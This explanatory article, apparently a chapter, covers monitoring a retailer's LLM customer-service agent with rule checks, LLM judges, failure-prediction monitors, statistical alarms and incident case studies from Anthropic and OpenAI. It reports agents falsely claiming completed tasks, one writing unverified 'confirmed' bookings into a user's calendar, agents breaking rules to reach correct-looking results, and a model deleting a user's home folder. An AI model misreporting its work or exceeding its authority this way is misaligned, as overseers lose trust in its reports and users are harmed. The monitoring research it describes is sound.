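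| LLM judge | Replies that answer the wrong question or lose track of the request | Confident false statements that it can't verify | $1,000 a day for every conversation, $50 for 5% of them |
| Human readers | New kinds of failure, and mistakes by the other three layers | Rare failures outside the sample | 10 hours of work a day for 200 conversations |

### Rules and checks against records

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested the first two layers on AI agents that gathered figures with tools and reported a total. The simplest rule checked only whether a run ended with an empty message or a bare tool call. In a set of 30 runs, it caught all seven in which the agent had silently given up, with no false alarms.

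Two further checks used the tool results. One recalculated the total from the figures the agent had received, and the other checked that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs. A statistical monitor trained to recognize normal runs caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. Dubey wrote the checks after studying failures in these same runs, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. On that set, the checks caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 successful runs. Zero false alarms in 64 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%, which would mean thousands of false alarms a day on the retailer's traffic.

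The result of a check also depends on which record it uses. The retailer's search service returned a policy that allowed 60 days, so the false answer about the coat would pass a check against the tool result. Only a comparison with the current policy would reveal the error. Dubey acknowledges that a wrong but well-formed value looks normal without an outside reference.

A database can also show the right result when the agent broke the rules to get there. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this corrupt success and analyses 131 cases from airline tasks. The retailer's agent, for example, might refund the right customer without first confirming her identity. The same analysis found that the benchmark's strict database comparison could also penalise a legitimate alternative solution. The retailer therefore needs to check important steps as well as results, and someone should read a sample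 of what each check flags.

A failed check can also trigger a repair. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. A plain second attempt fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, but not the right answer, raised this to 45%. Retrying with that information increased the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. A retry wouldn't help if the tool kept returning the same wrong result, and the retailer can't simply rerun a step that has already sent money to a customer.

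### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent may tell a customer that her refund is on its way when the payment system has no record of one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by agents built on eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (36%) they claimed to have completed the task. These false successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The difference may have other causes, since only the telecom tasks allowed such a check.

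An unverified claim can also spread into other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent said it had booked two flights, although it had not checked the booking page. The agent then added both flights to the user's real calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed".

Advani tested whether LLM judges could distinguish false successes from real ones. Judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success (guessing scores 0.5). Five judge models, each tested with several kinds of instructions, all scored below 0.65, including those given the full task specification. The best score, 0.64, came from a judge that did not see the agent's closing message. Judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent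 had finished.

A much simpler program did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It learned from labelled runs which words and pairs of words tend to accompany false success. It took about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. Checking the retailer's 100,000 conversations would therefore take about two minutes of computing instead of 111 hours, although many judge calls can run at the same time.

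Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the simple program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. These figures exaggerate the gap because false successes were much more common in the judge's test set. Multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall gives the base rate, the share of runs that were false successes. It was about 7% in the program's set and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect method that flagged 10% of runs in the judge's set would find only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the base rate.

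The program's score fell to about 0.7 or less when it moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining, though a simple version recovered to around 0.8 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. The judge models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The retailer needs neither method for refunds, because it can check the payment system.

Judges detect some kinds of failure better than others. Dubey measured one that caught 55% of failures overall, with false alarms on 5% of sound runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted content. The judge in the flight-booking study could generally spot false claims of completion from the tool calls. But the judge in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) labeled 99% of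 runs as failures, and its scores were no better than chance at ranking failed runs above sound ones. The retailer can't assume that a judge with good results elsewhere will work on its own conversations.

### Wu's automated reader

Wu's two studies of one personal assistant show how the layers work together over several months. In the first (June 2026), mentioned earlier, people reading the output caught about 70% of 22 incidents that 4,286 unit tests had missed. The failures had stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

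In four of the incidents, the system turned an error into a plausible story. In one, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages among the notes the assistant was about to summarise. The model looked for a theme in them and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models). The assistant sent the analysis to its user in a routine digest. In another, the system saved a technical alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to change his computer's security settings.

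Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the system's automated audits would have fully caught none of them beforehand. The checks added afterward gave at least partial protection against a repeat of 13. Some existing checks had never worked. For months, 67 of them ran an empty piece of code and reported a pass each time. Wu now tests every new check by deliberately causing the fault it should detect. The retailer could do the same by regularly adding a test conversation with a false returns deadline and confirming that its checks flag it.

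The second study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (October 2026), tried to automate the human reading. Every day, a program checks the assistant's output against five fixed rules based on past incidents. One rule detects error codes in text meant for the user, and another detects phrases such as "research shows" attached to a weak source. If a rule fires, an LLM judge reads the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation that does not appear in the text, and drops the reported problem if no quotation remains. Wu had reason to check the judge's claims, since an earlier version, shown only the first 2,000 characters of a complete report, had declared the report cut off.

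| Test of the automated reader | Result |
|---|---|
| Known failure patterns caught by the rules | 6 of 6 |
| New failure patterns caught by the rules | 0 of 4 |
| Sound texts wrongly flagged by the rules | 0 of 4 |
| Past incidents outside its reach | 16 of 24 |
| Verdicts in 12 days of live use | None |

The perfect score on known patterns is expected, because Wu wrote the rules from those incidents. The reader could not have caught 16 of the incidents, because they left no trace in the text. In one, a scheduled job never ran. This is the evaluation blindness described earlier, and reading the text more carefully would not fix it.

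The result for new patterns is less certain because it rests on only four cases, so the rules' true recall could be as high as about 50%. The test also left out the LLM judge, which might have recognised some of the new patterns. But in normal use the judge reads only conversations that a rule has flagged, so a failure that matches no rule never reaches it. The retailer should also give its judge a random sample of the conversations that no rule flagged.

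The 12 quiet days could mean that nothing went wrong or that the reader missed every failure. Wu had committed in advance to reporting a quiet period as a lack of evidence, and gives the precision as undefined. On August 18, shortly after this period, Wu noticed two false labels describing the reliability of sources in a nightly report. None of the rules could detect them, so Wu added a sixth rule the same day. The reader also had ten silent failures during development. On one of its first days in live use, for instance, it wrongly reported that its verdicts affected the system's quality scores, which they could not do.

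Both studies cover a single system, and the person who built and ran it also decided what counted as an incident. Wu classified the incidents with an AI collaborator and no independent labellers. The sample contains only failures that the tests had missed and someone later found, so it can't show how many failures the tests prevented or how many remain undetected. Even so, the studies are a good reason to have employees read real conversations as a customer would.

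Wu first ran the automated reader in shadow mode, an easily copied step in which the reader recorded verdicts without affecting anything. On the first day, it misclassified repeated star ratings as meaningless filler text. Wu fixed the rule before it could cause daily false alarms.

### Predicting failure during a run

A monitor that recognised a failing run early would let the retailer stop the agent before it issued a wrong refund. Several recent systems aim to do this. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that outperformed the strongest alternative they tested in all 24 settings. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a small model that is better than larger models, including GPT-4.1, at checking each step for the first decisive error.

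Outscoring another monitor isn't enough to show that a monitor works, however, because very simple methods can also score well. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A "monitor" that ignores the runs and gives every attempt a risk score equal to its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but it doesn't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

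The same problem affects real tests. In the researchers' data, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind a typical AUROC were between runs on different tasks or by different models. A method that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored up to 0.945. Monitors that read the first few steps scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when they had to distinguish good and bad attempts by the same model at the same task. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at a score of about 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks were difficult was more useful, because it showed where to spend the budget. Similarly, if the retailer's agent usually fails at certain kinds of request, the retailer could send those straight to human staff.

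The length of a run is another simple baseline. In the customer-service runs studied by Naagarajan and Streif, counting the steps gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for a method that compared the text with successful runs. Their best monitor scored 0.79, but it needed the model's internal activations, which a retailer using another company's model usually can't see. However, length is unreliable across tasks. Failed runs tended to be longer in the airline tasks and slightly shorter in the retail ones. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs in which the link between length and failure reversed after the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

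Even the best of these monitors would produce many false alarms where failures are rare. If 5% of runs failed and Naagarajan and Streif's monitor raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs, 25% of the runs it flagged would be actual failures. If 1% of runs failed, only 6% would be. They recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should read first.

Monitors may also need recalibrating for each system. Dubey's statistical monitor scored 0.53, close to chance, when it was moved from one agent model to another on the same tasks. It scored 0.89 after learning from the new model's successful runs.

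Finding the step where a run went wrong is even harder. In three of Naagarajan and Streif's test sets, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most agents had given up and the labels then marked the point where they stopped. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 11% contained a step after which success was impossible.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models had correctly named the step where failed programming runs first went wrong, by restarting agents from different points in those runs and measuring how often they then succeeded. For 66% of the models' labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the named step. This is a reason for caution about monitors such as AgentForesight, whose training labels for decisive errors came from agreement among several LLM judges.

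Failures are easier to recognise once the agent has finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents working on difficult research questions to state their confidence at every step. The agents' final confidence distinguished failures from successes well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the run. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so an early doubt might concern one they later dropped. Li and colleagues got better results by retrying after a low-confidence answer than by intervening during the run.

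The retailer could apply this by separating the decision to refund from the payment. The agent would prepare a refund, software would check it against the order and the policy, and the payment system would send the money only after that check.

### Correcting a judge's count

The formula given earlier turns the share of conversations that a judge flags into an estimate of how many really failed. To see where it comes from, suppose that the judge flags 8% of the day's conversations, that its recall is 70%, and that its false-alarm rate is 4%. Let *r* be the true failure rate. The judge flags 70% of the failures, which make up 0.70*r* of all conversations, and 4% of the rest, or 0.04(1 − *r*). These two groups together are the flagged 8%:

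0.08 = 0.70*r* + 0.04(1 − *r*)

0.08 = 0.04 + 0.66*r*

*r* = 0.04 ÷ 0.66 = 6.1%

The same steps give the general formula. If *f* is the flagged share, *c* the recall and *a* the false-alarm rate, then:

*f* = *cr* + *a*(1 − *r*) = *a* + (*c* − *a*)*r*

*r* = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Correctly flagged failures make up 0.70 × 6.1%, or about 4.2%, of all conversations. The judge flagged 8%, so about half of its flags are correct.

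The estimate is more sensitive to the false-alarm rate than to recall, because the false-alarm rate applies to the sound conversations, which are the great majority. If the false-alarm rate is 2% instead of 4%, the true failure rate rises from 6.1% to 6 ÷ 68, or 8.8%, and about three-quarters of the flags are right. With an equally plausible error in recall, which would make it 80%, and the original 4% false-alarm rate, the estimate falls only to 5.3%.

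### Using human labels to find the error rates

To estimate the two error rates, people need to read a random sample of the conversations the judge flagged and another of those it passed. Reading 500 of each would take five days at 200 conversations a day.

| | Judge flagged | Judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations that day | 8,000 | 92,000 |
| Conversations that people read | 500 | 500 |
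| Failures they found | 265 | 10 |
| Estimated failures in the whole group | 4,240 | 1,840 |

The last row scales up each sample to its whole group. The total is 6,080 failures, of which the judge flagged 4,240, so its recall is 70%. The judge also flagged 3,760 of the day's 93,920 sound conversations, a false-alarm rate of 4%. An analyst who forgot to scale up the samples would calculate a recall of 265 ÷ 275, or 96%.

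The readers should not see the judge's verdict before they decide. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the verdict, which may have drawn people towards it. With too few labels, the corrected rates can come out below zero. This happened to three of the four rates in one of the study's data sets, which had only three examples for estimating one of the judge's error rates.

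Even with enough labels, the estimate needs a margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for its variance, which for failures reads:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *r*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*c* − *a*)²

Here *n* is the number of conversations the judge read, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound and failed conversations that people labelled. The margin of error is about twice the square root of the variance. Dividing by (*c* − *a*)² makes the estimate very uncertain when the judge's recall is barely higher than its false-alarm rate, however many conversations it reads.

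Using the judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose people label 1,000 conversations chosen at random and find that about 60 failed. The margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points if the retailer uses these labels only to correct the judge's count, but 1.5 points if it ignores the judge and counts the labeled failures directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

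The judge is more useful for deciding which conversations people should read. The 1,000 labels in the table, divided between flagged and passed conversations, give a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Once the retailer knows the judge's error rates, it can also use the formula on days when nobody labels anything.

This works as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, even if failures become more or less common. But an update to the assistant can change them. Suppose the flagged share falls from 8% to 7% after an update. With the old error rates, the estimated failure rate falls from 6.1% to 4.5%, which looks like an improvement. But if the new model's errors are more convincing and the judge's recall drops to 50%, the true rate is 3 ÷ 46, or 6.5%, so the assistant has become slightly worse.

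*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a real case of this kind when comparing two models on a set of test questions. Using the same error rates for both models reversed the result, making the better model appear worse with high confidence. On biology questions, one judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as the difference between *c* and *a*, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The retailer should therefore label a new sample whenever it changes the assistant's model, the judge or the judge's instructions, and compare the error rates before comparing the failure rates.

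## Detecting a change and tracing its cause

Once the retailer has a corrected failure rate for each day, it has to decide whether a rise is ordinary variation or a sign that something changed. If something changed, someone has to find the cause among many updates by the retailer and its suppliers.

### Setting a baseline

A baseline includes both the normal level and the normal scatter. Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of its 100,000 daily conversations, or 2,000. (The retailer's figures in this section are invented too.) If every conversation had the same independent chance of failing, the daily count would have a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 44. But the count also varies because customers ask harder questions on some days and snow sometimes delays parcels. If such influences add a standard deviation of 100, the combined standard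 deviation is √(44² + 100²), or 109. A day with 2,130 failures is then only 1.2 standard deviations above average. An analyst who allowed only for chance would calculate 2.9 standard deviations and probably call an engineer.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) shows how this mistake can produce an apparent trend. It analyses how often cars with safety drivers left self-driving mode during road tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. If the monthly counts varied only by chance, this fall was nearly twice its standard error (the uncertainty of the estimate). But the counts had about twice the variance that chance would produce. After allowing for this, the fall was 1.3 standard errors, too little to distinguish from no change.

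The retailer should compare Mondays with Mondays and leave known incidents out of the baseline. It should also compare outcomes measured after the same length of time since the chat. Few customers who chatted last week have tried to return anything yet, so their count of refused returns will look better than the count for March.

A baseline that moves with the data can hide a slow rise in failures. If the failure rate rose by 0.02 percentage points a week, it would pass 3% within a year, yet stay within about 0.05 points of the average of the previous four weeks. A fixed baseline would reveal the rise, but it goes out of date when usage changes for harmless reasons. The retailer can keep both baselines and investigate when they diverge.

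### Choosing a threshold

A control chart, which factories have used for about a century, plots each day's result and raises an alarm when that result is too many standard deviations from the baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring of language models in the same terms. The alarm is raised the first time a statistic calculated from the data so far exceeds a threshold, and the choice of threshold controls how often false alarms occur.

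A low threshold causes false alarms and a high one delays detection, so Pan and colleagues recommend basing the choice on what false alarms and delays cost. Suppose a false alarm wastes $1,000 of an engineer's time and two real faults occur each year. Each fault raises the daily count by two standard deviations and costs $5,000 a day until it triggers an alarm.

| Threshold (standard deviations above baseline) | False alarms a year | Average days to detect a fault | Cost a year |
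|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 | 1.4 | $39,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.0 | $28,000 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 3.2 | $35,000 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 | $64,000 |

Many factories use a threshold of three standard deviations, which would cost more than twice as much here as a threshold of two. If a fault cost only $500 a day, a threshold of 2.5 would be the cheapest of the four.

### A fault in 0.8% of conversations

Suppose one group of servers, handling 0.8% of the retailer's traffic, develops a fault that raises the failure rate there from 2% to 20%. The overall rate becomes:

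0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 20% = 2.14%

The fault causes 144 extra failures a day among 800 conversations. The retailer's chance of noticing depends on how many outcomes it knows and how it groups them. In the table, "1% rated" means the retailer learns the outcome of a random 1% of conversations. Ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be less reliable because unhappy customers rate more often.

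| What the retailer compares | Normal failures | Failures with the fault | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome, one day, chance variation only | 2,000 | 2,144 | 3.3 |
| Every outcome, one day, with day-to-day variation | 2,000 | 2,144 | 1.3 |
| 1% rated, one day | 20 | 21.4 | 0.3 |
| 1% rated, ten days | 200 | 214 | 1.0 |
| Every outcome, faulty server pool only, one day | 16 | 160 | 36 |
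| 1% rated, faulty server pool only, ten days | 1.6 | 16 | 11.5 |

If the retailer knew every outcome and days differed only by chance, a threshold of three standard deviations would catch the fault on the first day about 60% of the time. With realistic day-to-day variation, it would do so about 5% of the time. If only 1% of outcomes were rated, the extra failures would take about 85 days to add up to three standard deviations, even if days differed only by chance.

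Splitting the results by server pool helps more than collecting a hundred times as many outcomes. The split concentrates the extra failures in a small group, and it helps distinguish a fault in one pool from a snowstorm, which affects the other pools too. One day provides only eight ratings from the faulty pool, but combining ten days provides enough.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found a similar effect in tests on partly artificial data, where quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild fall at any of three sampling rates, while one that tested each topic separately detected it at all three.

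Checking many segments produces more false alarms, however. Suppose the retailer has 125 equal pools and rates 80 conversations from each over ten days. If sound pools average 1.6 failures, about three of them will have at least five by chance alone. Raising the alarm threshold to nine failures reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 0.4%, and the faulty pool still triggers the alarm 99% of the time. The usual way to set such a threshold is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall false-alarm rate the team will accept by the number of segments.

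The stricter threshold has little effect on detecting a fault this concentrated, but it would hide a faint one. Combining every category also makes the groups too small. With 125 pools, ten languages and 20 tasks, the average combination would have four conversations a day. The retailer should choose segments that match likely causes, such as the server pool, model version, document version and language.

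### Testing every day

If a test wrongly reports a change 5% of the time, a retailer that ran it daily would get about 18 false alarms a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model. Li measured how often this happens with the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% level after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

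A control chart also raises occasional false alarms, but at a rate the retailer can choose. It tests each day separately, so it misses a long run of slightly bad days. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart catches such runs by adding up the deviations from day to day. Each day, the retailer takes the number of standard deviations that day's figure is above the baseline, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes 5.

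The diluted fault raises the daily count by 1.3 standard deviations, so the CUSUM total grows by about 0.8 a day and passes its threshold of 5 after about a week. An ordinary chart with a threshold of three standard deviations would take about three weeks on average to detect the fault. If the days are independent, CUSUM would also raise fewer false alarms, about one every 930 days compared with one every 740.

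An e-process offers a stronger guarantee by treating the data as a series of bets. The retailer starts with an imaginary $1. After each checked conversation, it doubles the balance if the conversation failed and multiplies it by 0.9796 if not. At the normal failure rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.9796, or 1, so the bets make no profit on average. As long as the rate stays at 2%, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 to 5%, however often anyone looks. If the failure rate rises to 4%, the balance typically reaches $20 after about 380 checked conversations.

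That guarantee can slow detection. After 1,000 conversations at the normal rate, the balance will usually have shrunk to less than a cent, and the same fault would then take about 1,200 conversations to detect. CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero, but it doesn't limit false alarms over an unlimited time.

These calculations can also fail on real data, where one bad day often follows another. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested sequential detectors on real forecasting data, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold. The study recommends counting a detector's alarms on clean data and checking how strongly observations depend on each other before relying on the detector's guarantee.

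*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets its thresholds by running the detector on conversations in which nothing changed, then choosing the most sensitive threshold that raises an alarm in no more than 5% of them. The retailer could do the same with past periods that it believes were free of faults. It would need many such periods to estimate the false alarm rate well, and some of them may contain a fault that nobody found.

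When quality scores fall, the cause may also be a change in the LLM judge. Li checks for this with an anchor set, a collection of human-labelled examples that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the examples and labels are fixed, the judge must have changed if its scores move away from the labels. In tests with a real update to a judge model, this method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to stricter judging instructions, it did so in 110 of 120.

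### Anthropic's three product changes in spring 2026

Faults that produce error messages can be quick to diagnose. On November 27, 2026, Anthropic announced at 10:34 that it had identified the cause of a rise in failed requests, and at 10:40 that it had deployed a fix (*Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). By contrast, a decline in quality earlier that year took weeks to explain.

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, not to changes in the underlying models. The company's public API, through which other businesses use the models, was unaffected. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

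| Change | Dates in effect | Who was affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | The model thought less before acting |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a pause | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who left a session idle for over an hour | The model became forgetful and repetitive |
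| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | The quality of code fell |

The first change was deliberate. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users in a message inside the program. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the company reversed the change. Its tests had detected the loss of quality, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind.

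The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete that reasoning once, after an hour without activity, to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Instead, the program deleted it at every later turn, sometimes in the middle of a task. Anthropic believes this also used up customers' allowances faster, because the altered requests could no longer use stored results from earlier ones.

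Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

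The third change added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

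A small drop in a model's test score is easy to miss. If a model solves 80% of the tasks in a test and an engineer runs the old and new versions on separate samples of 100 tasks each, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take about 1,400 tasks for each version, although running both on the same tasks usually requires fewer.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Because the changes affected different people at different times, together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The infrastructure faults of 2025 had confused the company in a similar way.

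If Anthropic's explanation is right, complaints about new sessions should have fallen between April 10 and April 16, at least among users who had installed the fix, because none of the three changes was in effect then. Anthropic published no daily complaint counts that outsiders could use to check this.

### An outside user's logs

One user tried to measure the decline before Anthropic explained it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* and LeadDev credit the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The fullest first-hand version is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* by benvanik (2026), who had Claude analyse 6,852 of his session files, containing 234,760 tool calls.

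The most useful measure was the number of files the model read per edit, which fell from 6.6 (January 30 to February 12) to 2.0 (March 8 to March 23). The share of edits to files the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Anyone with the logs can calculate these figures without judging whether an answer was good, so the retailer could use similar ones, such as how often its agent looks up an order before changing it.

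The report blamed a cut in how much the model reasoned before acting. It estimated that the typical length of this reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, and said that users could no longer see the loss once Anthropic hid the reasoning between March 5 and March 12. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, not how much the model thought. To explain the estimated decline, he pointed to the lower default effort and to a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to think.

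The report's weekly figures fit its estimate of when the reasoning declined. The ratio of reads to edits fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, well before Anthropic hid the reasoning. Most of the fall also came before Anthropic lowered the default effort in March, so that change can't have started it, and the change of February 9 fits the dates better.

The user's work had changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he expanded to five to ten or more, across ten projects. Judging from the percentages, the good period contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one. Because different work could account for part of the shift, the logs are only weak evidence of its cause, though they are good evidence that the tool behaved differently for this user.

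### From reports to a repair

The investigation begins by grouping the reports by what they have in common. Willison (2026) quotes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In most of them, users had given the model full access to their computer without protective restrictions, and the model tried to redefine the location of the home folder for temporary use but deleted the real folder by mistake. A single report would probably not have revealed that combination of conditions.

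The retailer should divide the number of reports in each group by that group's number of conversations, as in the earlier example of customers who write in Spanish. It should also check the group's rate in previous months, because some groups may always have complained more.

Next, someone matches the groups to recent changes. They need a dated list such as Anthropic's *Changelog*, which gives the contents of each Claude Code version. The retailer's list should also include new documents, altered instructions, experiments and announcements from suppliers. The relevant date is when the conversation took place, not when the customer complained. The customer with the coat learned of the error on 14 June, but the cause must date from 12 May or earlier. The date of an alarm is also different from the date of the change, and Farran finds that many existing methods confuse the two. With CUSUM, the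 last day on which the total was zero gives a rough estimate of when the problem began.

A matching date is only a clue, so engineers then try to reproduce the failure. They should run the same requests through the old and new versions many times, with everything else unchanged. A fault that occurs in 20% of attempts will almost certainly appear at least once in 14 attempts, but an ordinary failure that occurs in 2% of attempts also has about a one in four chance of appearing, so engineers have to compare how many times each version failed. They also have to recreate the customer's circumstances, such as an hour's pause in the session.

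OpenAI used this approach in October 2025, when users complained about its programming agent, Codex, but the main product figures showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team linked each report to the hardware that had produced the reply and moved all employees to the same set-up as customers. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Engineers examined over 100 reports a day, while a separate group proposed causes and tested them one by one.

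The team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. Quality also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long session to save space. A bug that made replies switch language mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

According to Fitch, an outside developer, the search missed at least one other fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, which Fitch published in January 2026, reports that a security change released on October 1 had altered the settings some programs received when Codex ran them. The fault produced no obvious error message and appeared only in the public version, on computers with certain configurations. OpenAI had run evaluations on the affected versions, but probably not on computers configured that way. Failing to reproduce a problem is therefore weak evidence that users imagined it.

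If a recent change is the likely cause and is easy to reverse, the retailer should roll it back before it understands the details. Reversing several changes at once stops the harm sooner, while reversing them one at a time shows which was responsible. For a serious failure, the retailer could reverse them all and then test each one separately. But it shouldn't let software roll back changes after every alarm, because in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage.

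Someone must also check that the rollback worked. One Reddit user cited by InfoQ reported that Claude Code's instructions still contained the length limits after Anthropic had announced their removal. A fall in failures the next day is weak evidence, because more ordinary days often follow unusually bad ones even if nobody does anything. The evidence is stronger if failures fall in the affected group and stay the same elsewhere.

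A rollback doesn't correct the answers customers have already received. The retailer should tell those affected which answer was wrong, what the correct rule is and what it will do for anyone who relied on the mistake. It can publish a short notice while still investigating. OpenAI announced its plan for Codex before it had any findings.

Anthropic's communication went less well. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit" and had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic denied lacking transparency and reset every subscriber's usage limits. It published its full explanation seven weeks after the first change.

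Finally, the retailer adds a regression test, which checks for the same failure before every later release. In the coat example, the test would submit a question about a sale item and compare the answer with the current policy. As with Wu's checks, an engineer should confirm that the test fails on the faulty version. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each repair as a new version and comparing failure rates before and after it, because a repair can introduce new faults.

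### Releasing changes gradually

In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small random group of users, then to more users in stages if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic promised to do this for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. It also promised broader evaluations and soak periods, during which a change stays at one stage long enough for problems to appear.

Suppose the retailer gives 1% of its customers a new version that fails in 3% of conversations instead of 2%. These customers have about 1,000 conversations on an average day, so 30 will fail instead of 20. A sale or a snowstorm affects them and the customers on the old version equally, so the retailer can compare the two groups' failure rates on the same day. If the retailer knew every outcome, it would count about 300 failures over ten days instead of 200, far more than chance could explain.

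The result is much less clear if people have to check the answers. If they read 100 conversations from each version a day, after ten days they will have found about 30 failures in the new version and 20 in the old one, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a test at the 5% level, they would need to read about 3,800 conversations from each version, which would take 38 days. The retailer should therefore run its automatic checks against the returns policy and order records on every conversation in the trial.

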